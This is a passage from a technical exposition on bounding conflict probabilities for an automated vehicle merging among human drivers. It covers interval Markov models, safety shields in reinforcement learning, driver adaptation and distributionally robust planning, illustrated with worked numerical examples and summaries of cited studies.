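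In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small tolerance by deviating. The smallest tolerance that works in this example is 0.75, which she achieves by yielding 75% of the time. She could then lower her expected cost by 0.75 by always holding if *q* is really 0.01, or by always yielding if it is 0.05. This tolerance is large compared with the cost of yielding, which is 2.

To find a robust equilibrium, He and Parker again add nature as a player, but now nature tries to minimise the sum of both players' payoffs. An equilibrium of this three-player game need not be robust. In one of their examples, a pair of actions gives the first player 2*p* and the second 1 − *p*, with *p* between 0.2 and 0.4. The payoffs add up to 1 + *p*, so nature picks *p* = 0.2 and the second player receives 0.8. She would get only 0.7 by changing her action, so she has no reason to deviate. But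 if *p* were 0.4, she would receive 0.6 and would deviate.

The program therefore has to test every candidate. It holds each player's policy fixed in turn and computes the most the other player could gain by deviating, under any permitted probabilities. It keeps the candidates for which neither player can gain, and picks the one with the highest worst-case total payoff. In one game where two robots each minimised their costs, the program found no robust equilibrium, even though the intervals were only 0.02 wide.

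In a robust equilibrium, nature minimises the players' total payoff rather than maximising the conflict probability, so the equilibrium alone does not give a bound on conflicts. Engineers would have to fix both policies and compute the worst-case conflict probability separately. The result would hold only for drivers who follow the equilibrium policy, so engineers would also need evidence from the recordings that drivers do so.

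### Independent intervals

These algorithms assume that nature can choose the probabilities separately for each state and action or, in a game, for each state and pair of actions. This assumption, called *rectangularity*, allows a program to solve many small problems instead of one large one, but it also lets nature combine probabilities that could not occur together.

Suppose the vehicle goes only after the driver has slowed down, and she then decides again whether to let it in. If she holds the second time, the vehicle aborts as before. The model has one state for each of her decisions, and in both states the interval for the probability of yielding is 0.754 to 0.946. The conflict probability is highest when she yields with probability 0.946 at the first decision, so that the vehicle goes as often as possible, and 0.754 at the second, so that she holds as often as possible. The worst-case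 conflict probability is therefore 0.946 × 0.246 × 0.05, or 1.16%.

If the same unknown probability *y* applied to both decisions, the conflict probability would be *y* × (1 − *y*) × 0.05. Its maximum within the interval is 0.93%, at *y* = 0.754, so the policy would meet the 1% limit, which it fails under independent intervals. Combining the recordings of the two decisions would narrow both intervals, but the worst case could still have a different value for each decision.

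Independence makes the bound more cautious but keeps it valid, because the linked probabilities are among those that nature may choose. Models that describe the links more accurately are often too hard to solve, and He and Parker note that this is true of many non-rectangular models even with a single decision maker.

### Fixed or changing probabilities

The intervals can describe probabilities that are unknown but constant, or probabilities that may change each time the encounter returns to the same state. For opposed players and an unlimited horizon, He and Parker prove that nature has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so both interpretations give the same value.

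With a fixed horizon, nature's choice can depend on the time left. Suppose one step from a certain state can lead either to a tight gap, which has a 2% probability of ending in a conflict in the next second, or to a slow drift, which has a 5% probability of ending in a conflict after two more seconds. With two seconds left, nature favors the tight gap because the drift would take too long, but with three seconds left it favors the drift. If the encounter passes through this state twice, nature can choose differently each time.

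If the true probabilities are constant, the computed bound is still valid but may be higher than necessary. For human drivers, allowing the probabilities to change is often more realistic. The share of drivers who yield may differ between rush hour and late evening, and the bound still holds as long as every value stays inside its interval.

### Transitions that may be impossible

Because He and Parker require every possible transition to have a lower probability bound above zero, the same transitions remain possible whatever probabilities nature chooses. A program can then work out in advance which states can never reach the target.

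A driver action that never appears in the recordings does not meet this requirement. If none of the 200 drivers swerved, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of swerving runs from 0 to about 1.8%.

Leaving swerving out of the model changes the worst-case probability of a conflict within a fixed number of steps, but the choice of its lower bound hardly matters. Suppose swerving leads to a conflict 30% of the time and holding does so 5% of the time. In the worst case, 1.8% of drivers swerve and the other 22.8% who do not yield hold. The conflict probability is then 0.018 × 0.30 + 0.228 × 0.05, or about 1.7%, compared with 1.23% without swerving. This result is the same whether the lower bound for swerving is zero or 0.0001. The backward calculation also works with lower bounds of zero, since it does not rely on a fixed list of possible transitions.

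With an unlimited horizon, the result can depend on whether a lower bound is zero or just very small. Suppose no recorded driver yielded in some situation, and a vehicle waits at the end of the ramp until somebody does. If the lower bound on yielding is 0.0001, the vehicle eventually merges with probability 1. If it is zero, the worst case is that nobody ever yields, and the guaranteed probability of merging is 0. A modeller who adds 0.0001 only because the software requires a positive number has therefore created the guarantee. Over a fixed horizon of 100 encounters, the same lower bound guarantees a merge with a probability of only about 1%.

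*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* calls an IMDP *stable* if every transition is either impossible or has a positive lower bound, and *unstable* if some transitions have a lower bound of zero and a positive upper bound. In a stable model, finding the states from which success is certain or impossible works exactly as in an ordinary MDP, regardless of the size of the probabilities. In an unstable model, nature can remove transitions by setting their probabilities to zero, so this step becomes a game against nature.

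The difference matters most for requirements without a deadline, such as "after every aborted merge, the vehicle eventually returns to a safe distance". For a stable model, a program can first find the states from which success is certain and then maximise the probability of reaching them. In an unstable example from the paper, this method gives a policy that succeeds with probability 1/3, although another succeeds with probability 2/3.

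Programs track such requirements with an *automaton*, a machine that reads the sequence of states and records whether the requirement is being met. Compact automata sometimes have to guess how the sequence will continue. Some kinds of guessing are harmless in an ordinary MDP or a stable IMDP, but in an unstable IMDP, nature can make a guess wrong by later removing a transition. An unstable IMDP therefore needs an automaton that can choose using only past events and still succeed against an opponent, and such an automaton can be much larger.

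The paper argues that models learned from experience are naturally stable, because every observed transition has a positive estimated probability. A driver model built this way is stable because it assigns zero probability to any response that isn't in the recordings, so the resulting bound does not cover a driver who swerves if no recorded driver did.

The paper's two algorithms apply only to stable models, and its experiments use only stable models, the largest with 14.9 million transitions. For unstable models, the paper describes a translation into a game with a separate state for each corner of nature's permitted set. The number of corners can grow exponentially. Engineers who want to include unseen driver actions can avoid this translation by bounding the probability of a conflict over a fixed horizon.

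## Training a driving policy under a safety bound

The worst-case calculation applies to a policy that already exists. Reinforcement learning finds one by trying actions, some of which are dangerous. Engineers can impose the 1% limit during training as a penalty in the reward, as a constraint on the expected number of conflicts, or as a shield that removes risky actions before the vehicle can take them.

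### Penalties, constraints and shields

The simplest method subtracts a penalty C from the reward for every conflict. In the merge, a completed merge is worth 1 to the vehicle, an aborted one −2 and waiting 0. If drivers yield with probability *y* and *q* is 0.05, the expected reward for going is

y − 2(1 − y) − 0.05 × (1 − y) × C.

With C = 40, this is positive only if *y* is above 0.8, so under the best policy the vehicle goes only when the risk is below 1%. But 40 is the right penalty only for these rewards. If the designers double the value of a completed merge, the vehicle goes whenever *y* is above two thirds, and the risk can reach 1.7%.

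Finding a good penalty by trial and error is awkward. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* varied the collision penalty between 1 and 5 in its left-turn experiments, with a reward of 1 for completing the turn. At a penalty of 5, the vehicle learned to stay still. A penalty also has no effect until the program has experienced the event it penalizes, so the method requires conflicts during training.

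A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the conflicts separate from the reward. The program maximises the expected reward J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J_c(π) is the expected number of conflicts per encounter under policy π, and d is 0.01. A common training method charges a price λ for each conflict and adjusts it as training proceeds:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_c(π) − d)).

The penalty per conflict rises while the policy causes more conflicts than the limit allows and falls when it causes fewer. The step size η sets how quickly the penalty changes. Designers no longer have to guess the penalty, but the policy may exceed the limit many times before the penalty settles.

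The constraint also limits only the average risk across encounters. In the recordings, going carries a risk of up to 2.25% in front of the 40 drivers who had closed the gap once and up to 0.375% in front of the other 160. A vehicle that always goes has an average risk of 0.75%, so it satisfies the constraint even though one encounter in five carries more than twice the permitted risk.

A *shield* instead checks each action against a model of the traffic. It requires this model but no experience of conflicts, so it can work from the first training step.

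| Method | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | No limit on conflicts | Usually fewer conflicts, at a rate that only testing can reveal |
| Constraint on expected cost | The policy may exceed the limit | The average meets the limit if training has converged and traffic resembles the training environment |
| Shield | Each decision meets the limit if the model is correct | The same, as long as the shield stays on |

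### A shield for the merge

Engineers can build a shield from the robust values of the previous section:

1. They fix the event, the horizon and the limit. Here these are a conflict, one encounter and 1%.
2. For every state s and action a, they compute Q(s, a), the worst-case probability of a conflict if the vehicle takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards.
3. They store the allowed actions for each state, which are those with Q(s, a) ≤ 0.01.
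4. At each step, the learning program chooses only among the allowed actions. In another version it chooses freely, and the shield replaces a forbidden action with an allowed one.
5. If a state has no allowed action, the vehicle takes the action with the smallest Q.

The shield always allows waiting, which carries no risk. Whether it allows going depends on the driver model:

| Driver model | Probability of yielding | Conflict probability if the vehicle goes | Going allowed? |
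|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate from 200 encounters | 0.85 | 0.0075 | Yes |
| Hoeffding interval from 200 encounters | At least 0.754 | At most 0.0123 | No |
| Hoeffding interval from 2,000 encounters | At least 0.820 | At most 0.0090 | Yes |

The third row assumes that 1,700 of the 2,000 drivers yield. This is the same 85% as in the second row, so only the uncertainty about the drivers has shrunk.

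A shield built on the single estimate would have let the vehicle go from the start. This does no harm if the true share is 85%, but the 200 encounters are also compatible with a share of 77%, at which going carries a risk of up to 1.15%.

The shield determines only which actions the vehicle may take. With 200 encounters, waiting is the only allowed action, so the program has nothing to learn. With 2,000, both waiting and going are allowed, and the program learns to go because going has a higher average reward.

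### Shields in driving simulators

Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura tried this idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), several years before the interval methods of 2026. They trained a vehicle to turn at an intersection without signals. They described the traffic as a stochastic game, then simplified it by assuming that each other car carries out a single manoeuvre with random deviations. In the experiments, they predicted that each car would hold its speed, within a margin that grew with time.

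Isele and colleagues trained neural networks to control a simulated vehicle making a turn. The vehicle could wait or start with one of three accelerations. Before each choice, the program compared the vehicle's predicted path with those of the other cars until the turn was complete, and removed every acceleration for which the paths overlapped. The network then chose among the remaining actions. One network learned to keep other cars from having to brake, and another learned to keep as far from them as possible. No collisions were recorded during training, which took 20,000 trials per network. As training progressed, the second network almost stopped passing within 10 metres of other cars, but it also ran out of time more often.

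The formal guarantee is much weaker than this record. It uses *Chebyshev's inequality*, which states that a quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². Isele and colleagues halve this bound because only deviations towards the vehicle are dangerous, which assumes that deviations in both directions are equally likely. For m other cars, the bound becomes m/(2k²). Their margin of six standard deviations gives a bound of 1.4% for one car. A 1% bound would require a margin of 7.1 standard deviations for one car and 22 for ten. They argue that drivers adjust to avoid a collision, which effectively widens the margin. The guarantee therefore assumes that drivers are not adversarial, which was true of the simulated drivers.

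*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, also from 2019, came closer to the shield described above. Its researchers divided positions into steps of two metres, used value iteration to compute the highest probability of completing the left turn without a collision after each action, and allowed only actions for which this probability exceeded 0.9999. They then trained a neural network on the allowed actions and ran each policy 10,000 times. These are the results with both a car and a pedestrian present:

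| Policy | Collisions | Average time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Trained with a collision penalty | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Random choice among allowed actions | 0.00% | 87.3 |
| Trained on allowed actions | 0.00% | 28.5 |

In the third row, the shielded vehicle picked its actions at random and still had no collisions, so its safety came from the shield rather than from training. Training made it three times as fast. The trained shielded policy took about 28% longer than the penalty-trained one, but it was faster when only a pedestrian was present, taking 17 steps against 23.

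The test cannot confirm the figure of 0.9999, because a policy that collided on average once in 10,000 turns would still get through 10,000 runs without a collision more than a third of the time. The simulated driver also followed the rules that the researchers had used to compute the allowed actions, so the experiment does not show what happens when the driver model is wrong. For the car and pedestrian together, the researchers allowed an action if it was acceptable for each alone, rather than solving the joint problem. If no action was acceptable for both, the automated vehicle braked hard.

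Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, describes a shield for automated parking that divides the problem in the same way. A trained controller follows a planned path through a car park, and the program creates a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian. The controller may use a brake or throttle command only if every shield allows it, and the shields never change the steering.

Cano Córdoba obtained the car's transition probabilities by sampling speeds and pedal positions at random, running each combination on a detailed simulation of a real vehicle, and counting the resulting changes in speed. The pedestrians are adults, elderly people or children, and each group has its own distribution of walking speeds. The experiments, run in the driving simulator Prescan, compared the shield with an automatic emergency brake that reacts to the expected time to collision. A shield can intervene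 earlier and more gently than such a brake, because it can change the speed moderately when a collision is only moderately likely.

Using one shield per pedestrian keeps each model small, but the shields can contradict each other if avoiding one person requires braking and avoiding another requires accelerating. The design does not specify how to resolve such a conflict. Cano Córdoba never encountered one in the experiments, since hard braking is nearly always safe at parking speeds, though it may not be on a motorway ramp. The risks also add up: if each of five shields permits a 1% risk, the total can approach 5%. The model also treats the pedestrian's movements as independent of the car's, so it cannot represent a pedestrian who stops to let the car pass.

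### One decision and a whole encounter

All these shields check each decision separately, so a series of acceptable decisions can exceed the limit. Suppose the vehicle may try again with the next car after an aborted merge, and the 1% limit applies to the whole series. With 2,000 recorded encounters, the shield calculates a risk of 0.90% for the first attempt, assuming that the vehicle will then act as safely as possible, which means waiting. After an abort, it repeats the calculation and allows a second attempt. A vehicle that uses both attempts has a worst-case risk of 1.06%.

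Classical shields avoid this problem by permitting no risk. They block every action that could ever lead to the unwanted event. Such a shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that for any limit on the event's probability strictly between 0 and 1, there are decision problems in which no shield can do both.

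Their proof uses a five-state example that translates easily into traffic. Suppose half the approaching vehicles are cars and half are lorries, going in front of either carries a 2% risk, and the limit is 1% per encounter. A policy that goes only in front of cars is safe, with an average risk of 1%, and so is a policy that goes only in front of lorries. A policy that goes in front of both has a risk of 2%, which exceeds the limit.

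Now suppose a car approaches and the vehicle is about to go. If the shield blocks the vehicle, it interferes with the safe policy that goes only in front of cars. If the shield lets the vehicle go, it has to block the vehicle in front of lorries, which interferes with the other safe policy. The right decision depends on what the vehicle would have done if a lorry had come instead, and the shield cannot observe that.

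A shield therefore has to make an assumption about the encounters that did not happen. The *optimistic* shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the vehicle would have acted as safely as possible in them. It keeps a running total of the extra risk taken so far,

Σ_k Pr(h_k) × [Q(s_k, a_k) − V(s_k)],

where Pr(h_k) is the probability of the events up to step k, and V(s_k) is the risk of the safest action in that state. The shield blocks an action that would take the total over the budget, which is the limit minus the unavoidable risk at the start. In the series of merges, the first attempt uses 0.90% of the 1% budget. A second attempt happens with probability 0.17 and would add 0.15%, so the shield blocks it. With cars and lorries, however, the total is exactly 1% whichever vehicle comes, so the shield always lets the vehicle go, and the overall risk is 2%.

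The *pessimistic* shield assumes that the vehicle would have taken the greatest possible risk in the other encounters. It guarantees that the vehicle stays within the limit, but here it blocks the vehicle from going in front of either cars or lorries.

*Saturated* shields lie between the two. They guarantee that the limit holds, and cannot allow any further policy without breaking it. One of them allows going in front of cars only, and another allows it in front of lorries only. To approach such a shield, Heck and colleagues start with the safest actions, then repeatedly add a recorded situation and choice to the allowed set, recompute the worst-case risk, and keep the addition only if the limit still holds. The order matters because a useless choice added early can use up allowed risk and rule out a valuable one later.

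The shield can also grow while the vehicle is running, but only between episodes. If it changed during an encounter, it could add "go in front of cars" whenever a car came and "go in front of lorries" whenever a lorry came, and the vehicle would go in front of everyone.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on three grid worlds and a power-management problem, with three agents and three limits for each. The results below are for a delivery drone in the smaller of two drone worlds. Its policy ignores safety and, without a shield, fails 24.0% of the time, which is above the 20% limit.

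| Shield | Failure probability | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed extra risk per decision | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from recorded runs | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The shield with a fixed allowance per decision never intervened, although the policy broke the limit. The classical shield blocked four in five choices. The shields built step by step stayed within the limit and allowed far more choices, but building them requires exact transition probabilities. For a merge, engineers could use the worst-case values from the intervals instead, which would make the shield more cautious. Engineers would also need many recorded situations, because even in small models most of these shields took tens of thousands of construction steps to become nearly as permissive as they would ever be.

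### When the shield blocks the data it needs

The shield blocks the vehicle from going when the interval is based on 200 encounters, but allows it when the interval is based on 2,000. If the vehicle has to collect the other 1,800 encounters itself, it may never get them, because always waiting teaches it nothing about what happens when it goes. The interval then stays just as wide, and the shield keeps blocking. The shield blocks an action in the same way whether the data show it to be dangerous or there are too few data to tell.

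*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies this dilemma. The program is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It counts transitions while it learns, uses the counts to calculate an interval for each probability, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the program can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%, even in the worst case within those intervals. If no action meets this bound, the shield allows those whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest.

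To address the dilemma, the researchers let the program bypass the shield in 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When they confined these random choices to allowed actions, the program tended to stop exploring once it had found one acceptable route. In two of the five test environments, this kept it from finding better routes.

In the merge, this remedy would make the vehicle go in 2.5% of encounters, because it has two actions to choose from. At the same yielding rate, it needs about 540 more attempts before the Hoeffding interval permits going, which would take about 21,600 encounters. At the worst-case risk of 1.23%, those attempts would cause between six and seven conflicts on average. That is 0.03% of all the encounters, well within an average limit of 1%, but each attempt would break a limit that applies to every decision to go. This would be acceptable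 in a simulator, but on a public road someone would have to justify the attempts to the other drivers.

Engineers can estimate how often drivers yield by recording human drivers who merge on the same ramp, so their own vehicle does not have to merge while they collect this data. The probability *q* is harder to estimate because it depends on how their vehicle aborts a merge.

Alternatively, the shield could be optimistic and use the lowest risk the intervals allow instead of the highest. With 200 encounters, the lowest risk for going is 0.05%, so the vehicle could go at once, and the shield would step in only if the data raised this figure above the bound. This gives up the guarantee when the vehicle has the least data. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with such a shield and tightening it gradually, which suits training in simulation better than training on the road.

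They compared their adaptive shield with an unshielded policy trained with penalties and with a shield computed from the true probabilities, running each configuration 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations during training as the true-probability shield. In one environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that it must not fall into. There the penalty-trained policy ended 99.2% of episodes unsafely, while the policy trained under the adaptive shield ended about 4% unsafely. It also earned less than half the reward possible under the true-probability shield.

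But the adaptive shield did not always meet its 5% limit. In a simulation of two aircraft on crossing paths, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. Most of the time no action met the limit, so the shield used the safest action it could find. It also kept the program on the first tolerable route. The program used that route often, so its intervals were narrow, and better routes looked worse only because the program had rarely tried them.

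How far ahead the shield looks can matter even more. In an environment with a profitable road that becomes dangerous late, shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer let the program take that road, and 40.1% of episodes ended unsafely. No episodes ended unsafely when the shield looked 100 steps ahead or more.

Each update to the shield also adds a chance of error. The default intervals in these experiments use imaginary prior observations and have no guaranteed error rate. The study's alternative, based on Hoeffding's inequality, divides the permitted error among the transitions but not among the updates, so the total chance of error can exceed the permitted level. Engineers can correct for this by planning the updates in advance and dividing the error among them too. If they allow ten checks in the merge and give each a tenth of the 5% error, the calculated risk of going after 2,000 encounters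 is 0.94%, which is still low enough for the shield to allow it.

### Learning when to intervene

A shield calculates when to intervene. *DESTA* (2021) instead learns when to intervene, using a Markov game between two learners. One maximises the task reward, while the other minimises safety violations and can take over the controls in any state. In the merge, the first would learn when merging increases its reward, and the second would learn when to override it. Both learners belong to the same vehicle, so the game does not model the human driver, who remains part of the environment. The second learner must also discover which states are dangerous, so it sets no limit on conflicts early in training.

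*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022) adds a safety requirement to *apprenticeship learning*, in which a program infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations and then learns a policy for it. The study extends this method from one agent to two, but the two do not interact. It therefore offers little guidance for a merge, where the danger arises from the combined actions of the vehicle and the driver.

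### Errors in perception

So far we have assumed that the shield receives the true state. A real vehicle must estimate the state from sensor data, and a shield given the wrong state may allow the wrong action. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use intervals to account for these perception errors. They assume that the probabilities of moving between states are known exactly but that the perception system's error probabilities are not. They count how often the system reports each observation o when the true state is s in a set of labelled examples, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each probability P(o | s). The union bound then gives a confidence level for all the intervals containing the true probabilities at once.

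If each error rate had a single value, the vehicle could update one belief about the state by Bayes' rule. Many beliefs fit the same observations when the error rates are given as intervals. Computing exactly which ones becomes intractable after a few steps, so Scarbro and Mangal use linear programmes to find a simpler set that contains them all. The shield allows an action only if every belief in this set gives at least a probability of β that the action is acceptable in the true state.

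Their worked example has two states, which could stand for a gap that is really open and one that is not. The vehicle starts with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 that the gap is open. The camera reports "open" with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 if it is, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is not. After one such report, the lowest possible belief is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. If going is acceptable only when the gap is open, the shield allows it for β = 0.5 and blocks it for β = 0.6.

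Scarbro and Mangal tested the method on four simulated tasks, none of which involves traffic. In one, an aircraft uses a camera to taxi along a runway. They report that the method improved safety over existing shields. The version with a guarantee was practical only for the smaller models, and a faster version based on sampling has no guarantee.

The threshold β does not directly limit the risk of conflict. Suppose going carries a conflict risk of 0.90% if the gap is open, as with 2,000 encounters, and 5% if it is not. To keep the overall risk under 1%, the vehicle must be at least 97.6% sure that the gap is open. From the example's lowest belief of 0.4, reaching that level takes eight "open" reports in a row. A camera can deliver eight frames in well under a second, but they count as eight reports only if their errors are independent.

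## Planning when drivers react to the automated vehicle

Every bound so far relies on recordings of drivers responding to other people. An automated vehicle on the same ramp will merge at different moments and into different gaps, and drivers may come to treat it differently from a human-driven one. The true probabilities may then lie outside the intervals, even if the engineers calculated the intervals correctly.

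### When the recordings still apply

A driver model remains valid under a new policy if a driver's response depends only on the recorded state and the joint action. Suppose the gap was long in 180 of the 200 recorded encounters, and 162 of those drivers yielded (90%). In the other 20 the gap was short, and 8 drivers yielded (40%). If an automated vehicle uses long and short gaps equally often, 65% of drivers will yield to it instead of 85%, and the conflict risk will be up to 1.75% instead of 0.75%. A model that contains only the overall share would still predict 85%. A model that includes the length of the gap remains correct, because the new policy changes how often each situation occurs but not what drivers do in it.

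Including the gap in the state helps only if the recordings contain enough examples. With 20 encounters, the 95% Hoeffding interval for short gaps runs from 0.10 to 0.70. Including the gap also does not help if drivers respond to something outside the state, such as what they expect an automated vehicle to do next.

The payoffs in the merge example show how much such an expectation could matter. Yielding gives the driver −1 whatever the vehicle does, while holding gives her −3 if the vehicle goes and 0 if it waits. If she expects the vehicle to go with probability *w*, holding gives her −3*w* on average, so yielding is better only if *w* is above one third. If human drivers usually go when they merge, she has a reason to yield to them. But the shield built from 200 encounters makes the automated vehicle wait every time, and a driver who learns this has no reason to yield. New recordings of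 encounters with this vehicle would show fewer drivers yielding, and the shield would continue to make it wait.

Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, found that drivers in a virtual-reality simulator responded differently to automated vehicles with different policies. The 50 participants crossed a four-way intersection and met three types of automated vehicle. One always yielded, one never did, and one decided with a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. For each type, the researchers fitted a *response map*, a linear formula that predicts the driver's acceleration from the recent positions of both cars, with a reaction delay of half a second. In one layout where the automated vehicle crossed first, drivers braked when the yielding or neural-network vehicle came close but accelerated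 when the never-yielding one did. The researchers attribute this acceleration to drivers expecting the vehicle to be out of the way soon.

The three vehicles also moved differently, so some of this difference may come from their speed, which a state can include. In a cleaner test, drivers would see vehicles with different reputations move identically.

The evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 lane changes in front of Waymo's automated vehicles with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of the Waymo vehicles and 9.6 metres in front of the human-driven cars, and most of the difference remained at similar speeds. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo vehicles (9.1% against 14.4%).

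Drivers who cut in front of the automated vehicle may be exploiting its caution, or they may have judged correctly that it brakes reliably. The researchers add that a Waymo vehicle keeps a longer distance to the car ahead, which changes the gaps available to other drivers. They treat the speed of the cars cutting in as a sign of exploitation. But these cars were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo vehicle, so they were pulling away from it, which makes a short gap less dangerous.

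*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews field studies in which people followed automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones. It also cites a dissenting study that attributes such reactions to trust in the technology rather than to how the vehicle drives. If that study is right, the probabilities in a driver model can change with drivers' trust even when the vehicle's policy stays the same.

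### Drivers who learn over many encounters

Drivers can also change their behaviour as they gain experience with a policy. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) studies automated cars that try to influence a driver, for example by nudging into the driver's lane to slow her down. Existing methods worked in the first few encounters, but with repetition people learned to ignore the car or avoid its influence.

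Sagheb and colleagues attribute this to planners that assume a driver always responds to a given action in the same way. In their model, the driver has a hidden strategy, and the car's actions affect both her present response and her later strategy. Planners that use a belief over driver types instead assume that the type stays fixed during the encounter, so the vehicle only has to identify it. In tests with 20 people in a driving simulator, and with others who interacted with a drone, their method maintained its influence across more than 25 encounters better than earlier methods did. The study aimed to maintain influence, so it gives no bound on conflicts.

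A vehicle on a public ramp rarely knows whether it has met a driver before, so engineers can only track the driver population as a whole. Suppose 85% of drivers yield at first, and the share falls by one percentage point a month as they learn that the vehicle gives way. The Hoeffding interval from 2,000 encounters has a lower end of 82%. After four months, the true share is 81%, below the interval. After six months, going carries a risk of up to 1.05%.

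Engineers could allow for this by lowering the end of the interval by five percentage points, but then the vehicle could not merge at all. They could also use only the latest 1,000 encounters, but that widens the interval from 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points on either side.

### Planning against a set of driver models

*Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2026), from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo, addresses the part of the problem that arises within a single encounter. It uses *model predictive control*, in which a vehicle plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. The human driver chooses from a short list of decisions, such as braking or driving on. A learned model p̂(y | x) gives the probability of each decision y, given the states x of both vehicles.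 The planner can therefore calculate how changing its own plan would change what the driver is likely to do.

The possible futures form a *scenario tree*, which splits at each step into one branch for each decision the driver could make. With two possible decisions and six one-second steps, the tree has 63 branching points and 64 possible endings. The vehicle has a separate action for each branching point, so it can brake if the driver keeps going and continue if the driver brakes. The tree grows exponentially with the number of steps, which limits how far ahead the vehicle can plan.

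At every branching point, the planner considers all distributions p within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learned one,

D(p ‖ p̂(· | x)) ≤ η,

and uses the worst of them. This is *distributionally robust* planning. It works backwards through the tree like robust value iteration, with this ambiguity set in place of the intervals.

The size of the set depends on how well the model has learned. The researchers train it with the same loss as behaviour cloning. The amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the true model equals the divergence between the true and learned distributions of situations and decisions together. For a logistic model, they state that with probability 1 − α this excess is at most

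r = (BR / √n) × (2 + √(2 ln(2/α))),

where n is the number of independent samples, B limits the size of x and R limits the size of the model's parameters. With B = R = 1 and 95% confidence, r is about 4.72/√n, or 0.047 for 10,000 samples. Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, in *Safe Interactive Motion Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Optimal Control*, had earlier outlined the method with a looser bound, about 12.1/√n, which gives 0.12 for the same data.

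The planner was tested on a simulated crossing. Both cars started 15 metres away at 20 km/h, and the probability of coming closer than the safety distance had to stay below 10%. A robust planner kept the safety distance in every branch, however improbable. A stochastic planner used the true probabilities, which no real planner could have.

| Planner | Samples | Average cost | Vehicle crosses first | Driver crosses first | Too close |
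|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | None | 188.55 | 1.71% | 98.29% | 0% |
| Distributionally robust | 1,000 | 45.32 | 50.00% | About 50% | About 0% |
| Distributionally robust | 1 million | 30.50 | 50.31% | 49.57% | 0.12% |
| Distributionally robust | 1 billion | 24.36 | 55.90% | 42.88% | 1.22% |
| Stochastic, true probabilities | – | 18.85 | 58.76% | 38.32% | 2.92% |

Even with 1,000 samples, the cost was three quarters lower than with the robust planner. However, this gain comes without a guarantee. In the simulation BR is 18, so at 95% confidence r is about 2.7 for 1,000 samples, and the formula for the probability that the set contains the true distribution gives a negative number. All the planners stayed well under the permitted 10%, partly because the method adds up overestimates of the risk at each point in the tree.

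The simulated driver followed the kind of rule that the learned model assumed. Under that rule, her decision depends on the sum of the two cars' times to the crossing, so she does not distinguish between arriving just before the automated vehicle and just after it. This is a very limited form of interaction. The vehicle also planned only once and did not update its plan.

### From an average error to one situation

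The number r limits the error averaged over all recorded situations, while the planner needs a limit for the situation it is in. The true and learned distributions share the same frequencies of situations, so the divergence between them is

D(joint) = average over x of D(p(· | x) ‖ p̂(· | x)).

Börve and colleagues use *Markov's inequality* to go from the average error to the error in a single situation. If a quantity is never negative and averages at most r, it is t or larger in at most a share r/t of cases. They choose t = √r. For r = 0.047, t and r/t are both about 0.217, so the error is 0.217 or larger in at most 21.7% of situations. Combining this with the 95% confidence in r gives a probability of at least 0.783 × 0.95, or about 74%, that the set contains the true distribution.

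In the merge, a learned yielding probability of 85% could then be as low as 58%, which gives a conflict risk of 2.1%, so the vehicle has to wait. To raise the lower end to 80%, t would have to fall to 0.009, which takes about 3.3 billion samples. By comparison, 10,000 encounters in a single situation give a Hoeffding lower limit of 83.6%. Börve and colleagues acknowledge that their planner improves slowly with more data and suspect that their bounds are too conservative.

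A more serious difficulty is that the 21.7% may not apply to the situations a planner chooses. The paper states its result for a given x, but the proof draws x at random from the same distribution as the recordings. A planner instead tends to choose situations in which the driver seems likely to yield, including some where the model overestimates how often she yields.

The result still applies after a moderate change of policy, but with looser bounds. If the new policy makes no situation more than *w* times as frequent as in the recordings, the average error is at most *w* × r, and the share of situations with a large error is at most *w* × 21.7%. For *w* = 5 the second bound exceeds 100% and is no longer informative. The tree creates a similar problem, because the plan relies on a separate set at each of its 63 branching points. With only five branching points, the union bound on the probability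 of an error somewhere in the plan already exceeds 100%.

### Conformal prediction and gradual changes of policy

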